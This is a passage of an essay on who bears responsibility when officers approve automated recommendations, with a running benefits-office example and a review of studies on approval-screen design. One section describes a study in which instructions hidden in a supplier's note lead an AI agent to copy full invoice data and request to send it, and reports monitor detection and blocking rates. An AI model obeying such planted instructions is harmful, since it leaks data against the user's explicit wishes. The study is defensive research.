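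By the same reasoning, a benefits manager who keeps the software's factory settings, knowing that officers approve almost every recommendation made under them, is as answerable as one who chose those settings. Managers cannot escape responsibility by avoiding this knowledge. Ivanković and Moles think that people control an arrangement's effects only if they can predict them, but the knowledge condition also covers what a person should have known. The office logs every approval, so the manager could find out in an afternoon.

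### When nobody seems to be responsible

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the usual division of responsibility for machines, in which the operator answers for a machine that works as its manual describes and the manufacturer answers for defects. Machines that keep learning while in use upset this division because neither party can predict what they will do. For example, an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic might leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and his company loses money. If nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible, there is a responsibility gap.

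A default can produce a responsibility gap even if the software is fairly simple. Suppose the claimant's case reaches screen A while the officer is off sick, and the benefit stops at 5 p.m. The officer didn't know about the case and could not have acted on it. The developer could not have predicted that the system would confuse these two men. The manager has never heard of either man and had assigned an officer to check. All three can say that they lacked control or knowledge in this case. Screen A creates the gap because it lets a decision take effect without anyone having to deal with the case. On screen B, the case would have waited until a person did.

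The gap is narrower than it looks. If the system recommends 3,000 stops a year and 2% are wrong, the manager can expect about 60 mistakes without knowing whom they will affect. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they do not guarantee that a machine will be free of errors. But a landlord who knows that one in 50 of his boilers leaks gas cannot excuse himself by saying that he didn't know which one. The manager chose to let stops take effect while officers were away, and can be blamed for taking that risk with people's income.

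### The moral crumple zone

One solution to the gap, which Matthias calls trivial, is to have a human expert verify each result and take responsibility for it. He rejects it because his example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer, is meant for places without such an expert. A benefits office does have officers, so its manager can switch from screen A to screen B and attach an officer's name to every stop. That closes the gap on paper but does not give the officer more time or better information.

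She then risks taking the blame for failures she could do little about. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which misled them. They shut off pumps that the automatic system had rightly started. Newspapers blamed human error, and one report mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to control.

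A pre-ticked box can produce a crumple zone in stages. The box makes approving quicker, so the manager raises the quota, and officers no longer have time to open page two. When a mistake comes to light, the log shows the name of the officer who approved it but not the quota. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same pattern in medicine, where a nurse takes the blame for not catching a chatbot's dangerous advice. People may readily accept blaming the human, since Nyilasy and colleagues found that people hold a human more responsible when her teammate is an AI system.

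Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press and the courts focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that patients' reports of pain were the technician's only sign of the fault, and that investigators had months to find the cause before the public heard about it. It is easier to blame a person who had some chance to prevent the harm, as an operator with an "Approve" button does.

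Someone who had a chance to prevent harm may deserve blame along with those who set the default. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. The safety driver was looking down, and police said she had been streaming a television show. The local police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault. But even if the driver was badly at fault, the company may have been too.

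### Dividing compensation and sharing blame

Suppose an inquiry concludes that the manager is 60% to blame for the claimant's loss. Is the officer only 40% to blame?

For compensation, the shares do have to add up to the total loss. If the claimant lost $1,000, a court might order one party to pay $600 and the other $400. Some legal systems would let him collect the whole sum from either party and leave the two to divide the cost afterwards, but he still gets $1,000 in total.

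Blame has no fixed total. Suppose the inquiry then discovers that the manager was innocent, because a software update had ticked the boxes overnight. If the total were fixed, the officer's share would jump from 40% to 100%, although she did the same thing with the same knowledge and the same time to read. In 1985 Michael Zimmerman argued along these lines that nobody's responsibility shrinks just because others are responsible too. The officer and the manager can each be fully to blame, much as two parents can be if neither feeds their child.

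A smaller part in causing an outcome need not mean less blame. A poisoner who gives what he believes is a lethal dose is no less wicked if it kills only in combination with somebody else's. So even if the officer contributed only part of the cause of the wrongful stop, which needed both a bad match and a click, the officer may be no less to blame.

The manager's conduct can still reduce the officer's blame by limiting what she can do. If a quota of 400 files a day leaves her no time for page two, she is less to blame for not reading it. She would be excused just as much if she had no time because a flood had closed the neighbouring office and created a backlog, though nobody is to blame for a flood. So the quota excuses her because it leaves her too little time, not because the manager takes on part of her blame.

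People do not seem to divide a fixed amount of blame among those who cause a harm. In *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm*, participants blamed an innocent person less when a negligent person had helped cause the harm, but they did not blame the negligent person less when an innocent person had also contributed.

The idea of a fixed total also makes responsibility gaps look larger than they are. The philosopher Trystan Goetze argues in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, that so many people contribute to an automated decision that it can be hard to assign more than a small percentage of responsibility to each. That is a problem for a court dividing costs, but one person's carelessness isn't less serious because 30 others worked on the project. Goetze proposes, without relying on percentages, that developers and the staff who deploy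 a system should take responsibility for what it does, even if they did nothing blameworthy. They should explain what happened, apologise and fix the problem, roughly as parents do when their child breaks a neighbour's window.

### What each person answers for

In the benefits office, the developer and the manager share the role of setting the default. Suppose the developer supplied the software with "Approve" already ticked and designed it to match people by name alone. The manager left the tick in place, set the quota and reprimands officers whose overrides turn out badly. The table shows what each should have to explain.

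| Matter | Developer | Manager | Officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of default | Why "Approve" came ticked | Why it stayed ticked | Nothing, since she had no say |
| Error rate | Why the system ignored dates of birth, and whether buyers knew | Whether anyone tested it on old cases | Whether she reported mix-ups she noticed |
| Information shown | Why the date of birth was on page two | Why nobody asked to have it moved | Whether she read what she had time to read |
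| Workload | Any claims about how fast officers could work | Why the quota left no time for page two | Whether she said that she couldn't keep up |
| Penalty for overriding | Nothing, unless the software ranks officers by their overrides | Why only bad overrides lead to reprimands | Whether she approved stops she thought were wrong |

Setting an error rate means choosing which mistakes to risk as well as how many. The designers of the lung-cancer program that Matthias describes made it report cancer when in doubt, because a false alarm is less dangerous than a missed tumour. A program that matches people by name alone will catch more undeclared earnings, but it will also cut off more innocent claimants. The officer cannot see this choice on her screen. The manager could have asked about it before buying the software, and the developer should have disclosed it without being asked.

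The penalty gives officers a reason to approve doubtful stops, so the manager is partly responsible even for approvals that officers give against their own judgement. Officers who give such approvals are also to blame.

How much each person is to blame depends on the facts. If the officer had time for both pages and ignored the second, she is seriously at fault, and the manager may be too, for never testing the system. With 400 files a day, most of the blame for the unread page belongs to the manager. If the developer had warned the office in writing that the system often confused people with the same name, that warning would strengthen the developer's defence and weaken the manager's.

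### Duties a professional has accepted

Professionals accept responsibility along with their authority and pay, so blaming whoever designed the system may seem to excuse them. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Verdicchio and Perin (2022) argue in *When Doctors and AI Interact* that people must likewise remain responsible when AI systems make mistakes in medicine, and they oppose full automation there. If officers expected only the manager to be blamed, they would have less reason to turn to page two. Being able to shift blame can be useful, as when judges tell courtrooms that the law forced them to release someone.

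The objection is right about proposals that place all responsibility on the people who set a system up. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends this for AI agents, together with strict liability, under which someone must pay for harm even if no one proves they were at fault. Strict liability could get the claimant his money quickly. But it does not depend on fault, so it cannot show that an officer who ignored page two did nothing wrong.

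Blame has no fixed total, so blaming the manager as well does not reduce the officer's blame. She still has to answer for the duty she accepted, but that duty has limits. If the job meant 40 files a day when she took it, taking it did not commit her to answering for 400.

Designers can also make an accepted duty harder to perform. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft they monitored more than they flew. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The stall warning stopped when the angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading, and it sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The crash killed all 228 people on board. The pilots made a basic error in a task they had accepted, but the design of the warning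 made that error harder to correct. Airbus also knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

If an officer with an impossible quota warns her manager that she is approving files without reading them, and the manager keeps the quota, the manager can no longer claim to have relied on her to catch the mistakes.

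## Presenting AI recommendations so that approval carries responsibility

A manager who wants to rely on the officer to catch mistakes has to make sure she can catch them, and that depends partly on the approval screen. Researchers have tested several changes to similar screens. Some made people better at rejecting bad recommendations, but one that experts often propose did not help in a recent trial.

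### What the officer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a person needs in order to reduce the risks of an AI system by overseeing it. They name four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including which action would prevent the harm.
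- Self-control: she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out, which also means being able to keep her mind on the task.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly.

On their account, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, but she is an effective overseer only if she also has fitting intentions. For example, an official who overrides a university's admissions system whenever it ranks a person of colour highly is fully responsible for doing so, but she makes the system more dangerous.

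These conditions largely match the control and knowledge conditions, but Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access as having sufficient knowledge. Taken literally, that definition would excuse the benefits officer for what she didn't know, whereas the knowledge condition also covers what she should have known. A good screen makes that knowledge available to her, so we can fairly blame her if she ignores it.

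| Condition | What the officer needs | How the office can fail to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A refusal that keeps the payments going | A second reviewer reverses all her refusals |
| Epistemic access | Both dates of birth and the basis for the match | The screen shows the match but not the dates |
| Self-control | Time and attention for each case | Each click opens the next of 200 files |
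| Fitting intentions | No personal reason to prefer approving | She has to write a report only when she overrides |

Refusing is still a real option for the officer even if it will lead to awkward questions, unlike the pseudo-choice in the drone experiment, so she keeps her causal power. The questions affect her intentions instead. Sterz and colleagues think that having to explain a decision could make overseers more attentive, but that a duty to report overrides could deter people from overriding when they doubt they can justify it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers cannot rule out bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by making the work satisfying.

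### Asking for a written reason

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested the effect of writing reasons for accepting or rejecting AI suggestions in a data science course at an American university. Students drafted a short research proposal, and an AI system returned eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and the researchers had designed the other four to contain typical AI mistakes, such as citing research that does not exist or recommending irrelevant data. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another 64 also wrote a brief reason for each decision.

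Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that chance could explain. So the requirement did not simply make students reject more of everything.

The students' reasons were often poor. They defended flawed suggestions with remarks such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", or repeated the benefits that the AI system had listed. Some correctly rejected every flawed suggestion with the comment "Not really necessary", which doesn't explain much about why they rejected it. Requiring reasons may have worked partly by slowing students down. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time spent on the eight decisions was about five minutes when they had to give reasons and two minutes when they didn't. But the extra time probably doesn't explain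 the whole effect, since a compulsory wait did not weaken the default in Steffel and colleagues' apartment experiment.

A written reason can also help show whether the officer agreed with the recommendation or just went along with it. "Name and date of birth match" is a claim her manager can check, while "undeclared earnings" only repeats the recommendation. The office could also ask her to type in the earner's date of birth, which appears only on page two. She might copy it without comparing it with the claimant's, but she could no longer say that she hadn't seen it.

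The office should ask for reasons for approvals as well as overrides, as Tao and colleagues did. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation, which made following it slightly easier.

### Approving one case at a time

Many AI writing tools return a list of suggestions and ask whether to apply them all. Tao and colleagues gave a third group of students this choice, and 32.3% accepted the whole list. Having students decide on each suggestion separately made almost no difference when they gave no reasons, as 30.8% still accepted all eight. Among students who also gave reasons, 15.6% accepted all eight, but the difference between this group and those who decided separately without giving reasons fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

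Batch approval is a bad way to make decisions about people, as Cigna's bulk denials showed. But if an insurer instead makes a doctor click once for each of 50 patients, the doctor may still not consider each case separately, even though each patient now has a separate record.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Screen D, where the officer decides first, is meant to make her think before the AI system's answer can influence her. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of doing this, which they called cognitive forcing functions. Tao and colleagues report that people were more critical of AI advice when it arrived after a delay or only on request. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers might judge a system's output better if they saw it only after making up their own minds.

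A trial published in November 2026 is a setback for this idea. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them the system was 96% accurate but deliberately reduced its accuracy from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60% on the next ten, then 50%, and finally zero. Half the participants saw the advice before answering, while the other half answered first and could change their answers after seeing it.

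Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. On the last ten, those who had answered before seeing the AI's advice scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who had seen the advice first. The first group's initial answers had not become significantly less accurate as the system failed, so they were abandoning correct diagnoses. Participants' confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner than their trust in the AI, so Schlicker and colleagues suspect that they doubted themselves more readily than the system. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse.

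Real systems seldom fail this fast or this completely. In the last stage the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. They meant this as a clue that something had gone wrong, but it may have confused people. The trial was also small. It is still good evidence that having people decide first is not enough if they can then defer to the machine.

Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read a scan both before and after seeing the AI system's result than towards one who had read it only afterwards. This finding is less reassuring if reading the scan first doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate, because the practice would then protect doctors from blame without protecting patients.

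The benefits office could make better use of the officer's first answer by not inviting her to change it. If she records "continue" and the system recommends "stop", payments could continue while a colleague decides the case without seeing either answer. Schlicker and colleagues did not test this arrangement. But once their system became unreliable, participants' first answers were better than their final ones, so a procedure that preserves first answers seems worth trying. Always preferring the first answer would mean losing good advice when the system is working.

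A first answer is useful evidence even when it doesn't improve accuracy, because it records what the officer thought before the recommendation could influence her. Nobody can reconstruct that from the log on screen B.

### Offering more than one option

A recommendation may influence people less if it comes with alternatives. The best evidence comes from medical alerts that did not involve AI. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, asked 402 American physicians to make decisions about two imaginary patients. One had back pain and wanted more oxycodone, an opioid. As the physician ordered it, an alert suggested one to four anti-inflammatory drugs instead. With one suggestion, 30.5% of physicians switched from the opioid. With two or more, 56.4% did. Across both patients, the share who chose an alternative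 to the current plan rose from 44.0% to 62.1%.

The longer list changed physicians' decisions, but the trial does not show that it improved them, because Altinger and colleagues designed the cases so that staying with the current plan was also reasonable. The result also conflicts with a well-known earlier experiment by Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir, in which 28% of physicians left the current plan when they had two alternatives, compared with 47% when they had one.

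Offering physicians three or four anti-inflammatories worked no better than offering two. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have grouped the drugs together and read the group's size as an implicit recommendation. If so, adding options can also steer people. A benefits office could list "stop today", "stop on Friday" and "stop and reclaim past payments" above a single "continue", and more claimants would probably lose their income, even though the officers knew nothing more about them.

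Alternatives seem more useful when they are rival answers to the question the person has to settle. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, propose showing a doctor two competing diagnoses, each with an argument for it, so that the doctor has to judge between them. In one version, two separate AI systems argue for different diagnoses. The researchers were still collecting data when they described the study. They plan to measure accuracy, and whether doctors regard the decision as their own and are prepared to defend it to an outside reviewer, which is close to what adoption means.

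In the claimant's case, the rival answers would be "the earnings are his" and "the earnings belong to another man of the same name". An officer who saw both would have an obvious reason to look for a date of birth. But a persuasive argument for the wrong answer could mislead someone who would otherwise have been right.

### Withholding doubtful recommendations

McLaughlin and Spiess proposed that algorithms give no recommendation in some doubtful cases, so that the person can use her own judgement without facing consequences for overruling the algorithm. However, people may respond badly to a system that sometimes gives no advice.

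Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with a series of personal finance decisions. Some participants received AI advice on every decision. Others received it on only some decisions and knew that the system advised selectively. The researchers withheld advice at random so they could measure the effect of the gaps separately from any improvement in the advice. When there were gaps, participants who considered themselves financially expert accepted more of the advice they received, while other participants tended to accept less. The researchers explain the first result by saying that people with firm views find it tiring to keep reconciling them with somebody else's.

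The advice in that experiment was always sound, so it was good that the self-rated experts accepted more of it. Accepting more advice could be harmful in the benefits office. If the system made no recommendation in doubtful cases, an experienced officer might reasonably take its remaining recommendations more seriously. But withholding recommendations helps only when the system can detect that a case is doubtful. A system that matches people by name alone can't detect that it may have confused two men with the same name, so it would still have recommended stopping the claimant's benefit.

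### Stating what the approval will do

An approval prompt can be accurate and still omit a fact the user needs to make the decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file, "report.csv", to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse unless she knows how the agent made the file.

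The researchers tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 per prompt. Each volunteer reviewed six requests that broke the user's instructions and six that did not.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
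| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the experiment was too small to confirm this. After adjustment, the estimated effect was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than with the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, both prompts resulted in seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

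In the invoice example, the consequence statement said that the attachment came from the full invoice data and that the agent would send it to the auditor, but not that this broke the user's instructions. Leaving that out is a good choice if approval is meant to express the reviewer's own judgement, because she still has to compare what will happen with what she wanted. But she depends on the software to find the consequence. In a separate test, the monitoring software detected 89.2% of violations, and a reviewer would get no warning about the rest.

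A prompt should probably also state whether an action can be undone, so that people know which requests deserve the most attention. Hossain and colleagues varied the details, history and consequences that people saw, but not whether they were told an action was reversible. Calling an action reversible could also mislead people, because the benefits office can restart a man's payments after an appeal, but he may have lost his flat by then.

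### When an AI agent should ask

Developers of AI agents also have to decide when a model should stop and ask. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's description of how it wants its models to behave, says that a model should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. OpenAI hopes to prevent mistakes such as deleting all of a user's files after a request to "clean up my desktop". It also wants models to take extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

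But OpenAI does not want its models to ask about everything. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it expects agents to fill in the details of a task themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith similarly want Anthropic's model, Claude, to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They expect Anthropic to give more detailed guidance for long tasks that Claude carries out with greater autonomy.

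When an agent is unsure what the user wants, a clarifying question is more likely than a confirmation prompt to get a real decision from her. She can answer "Delete 412 files?" with a habitual "yes", but "Should I delete these files or sort them into folders?" requires her to choose. An agent that is confident but mistaken won't ask a clarifying question, so irreversible actions need a confirmation as well.

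Both documents leave much to the model's judgement, which is better than requiring confirmation for every step, given approval fatigue. But publishing a rule does not guarantee that models will follow it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*.

### When safety leaves nothing to decide

A designer can remove the options that would cause harm instead of helping people judge recommendations better. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, leaving people a single action improved their decisions but made them feel less responsible. They did not shift that responsibility to the software's developer, whom they held about as responsible as other participants did.

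Leaving people two or four actions to choose from did not improve accuracy, so it did not work as a compromise. The software was also unrealistically good at removing the wrong actions. If a real system removed the right one, the person using it could do nothing about it, and it would be unreasonable to blame her.

This conflict is real, but preserving officers' responsibility is not a good reason to keep a hazard. If software can compare two dates of birth, it should block a decision to stop a benefit when the dates differ, even though officers would then lose the chance to notice the mistake themselves. The office and the developer would have to answer for the rule, which is fair because they chose it.

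Which options the software removes also matters. The officer still has a decision to make if it greys out "stop" when the dates differ, because she can continue the payments or ask for evidence. But if it greys out everything except "stop" when the dates match, her click adds nothing to the decision. An office that wants the software to work this way has decided these cases itself and should not put her name on them.

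Sterz and colleagues describe a method that makes this division explicit. The system produces a list of answers that is very likely to include the right one. If the list has a single answer, the system acts on it, and if there are several, a person chooses among them. This method has produced more accurate decisions for some tasks. The person is responsible for her choice from the list, and whoever sets the required confidence level is responsible for the cases she never sees.

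Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitoring software as an automatic block, without human reviewers. For one AI agent, it cut the share of unsafe effects that went ahead from 43.3% to 5.0%. A company that cares mainly about preventing such effects has a strong reason to install the block. The company could then ask a person only about requests the software cannot settle, such as whether a particular colleague should see a confidential file.

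### Eighty cases in six hours

No screen design can make up for a lack of time. Duke Health's *Comment*, which summarises a commentary on medical AI, lists time to assess a system's outputs as a condition of meaningful oversight, along with knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Of these conditions, time is the easiest for an office to check with arithmetic.

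Suppose the benefits officer has six hours a day for reviews and receives 80 recommended stops a day. That gives her 4.5 minutes for each. Reading page two takes only a minute, but a real check may also involve looking at earlier letters, ringing an employer and considering whether to write to the claimant first. If this takes 12 minutes on average, all 80 cases would take 16 hours, so she could decide only 30 a day.

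The office could assign three officers to the work, or let the other 50 cases wait while the payments continue. If it decides those 50 automatically, it should label the decisions as automated, tell the claimants so in their letters, and leave officers' names off. The manager should answer for these decisions, and the claimants should receive any explanation and human review the law requires for automated decisions. Where the law forbids stopping payments automatically, the office has to hire more officers or let the cases wait.

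The office must also choose which 30 cases the officer sees. Suppose 24 of the 80 were matched by name alone, because the wage record is a scan the software cannot read. In the other 56, both the name and the date of birth match. The error rates below are made up for illustration.

| Basis for the match | Cases per day | Share that are wrong | Expected mistakes per day | Cases the officer decides |
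|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 24 | 1 in 10 | 2.4 | All 24 |
| Name and date of birth | 56 | 1 in 200 | 0.28 | 6, chosen at random |

With this selection, the officer sees about 2.4 of the 2.7 mistakes expected each day, compared with about one if the office picked all 30 cases at random. The six random cases also help the office notice if the software starts failing on matches that are normally reliable. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions than a doctor treating patients under time pressure, because they can look for patterns across many cases.

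A quick look at all 80 cases is better than a careful look at 30 only if it catches more mistakes. If the officer catches 70% of the mistakes in the 30 cases when she spends 12 minutes on each, she prevents about 1.7 wrongful stops a day. To prevent as many at 4.5 minutes a case, she would have to catch about 63% of the mistakes in all 80. The office can test whether she does by planting known errors among the cases and measuring how many the reviewers catch, as Neely (2026) suggests in *A human in the loop is not a control*. The planted files should be fictional, so that no real claimant loses money when a reviewer misses one.

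For the 30 cases that she decides, the screen could work like this:

- The wage record and the claimant's details appear side by side, with both dates of birth visible, and the payments continue until she makes a decision.
- She records whether the earnings are the claimant's before the recommendation appears. If she and the system disagree, a colleague decides without seeing either answer.
- No option is pre-selected, and she writes a sentence of explanation whichever one she chooses.
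- Beside "stop", the screen states the consequence, for example that the claimant will lose $210 a week from Friday and that an appeal takes about ten weeks.
- A button marked "not checked" returns the file to the queue, and the manager sees how often she uses it.

The requirement to write reasons has the best experimental support of these features. The "not checked" button is untested, but it gives an officer who has run out of time an honest alternative to approving a file she hasn't read. It also prevents the manager from later claiming ignorance of the backlog.

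The officer also needs support beyond what is on the screen. Her manager should examine a sample of her approvals as well as her overrides, so that overriding is not riskier for her than approving. Thirty careful checks a day are also tiring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI systems erodes the skills people need to oversee them. It recommends that employers rotate overseers, train them to recognise their own fatigue and give them work that maintains their skills. It is a position paper rather than a trial, but an officer who sometimes handles claims without a recommendation would at least keep in practice.

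If 120 recommended stops arrive one morning, the officer can still decide on only 30, and the manager has to explain what happened to the other 90.
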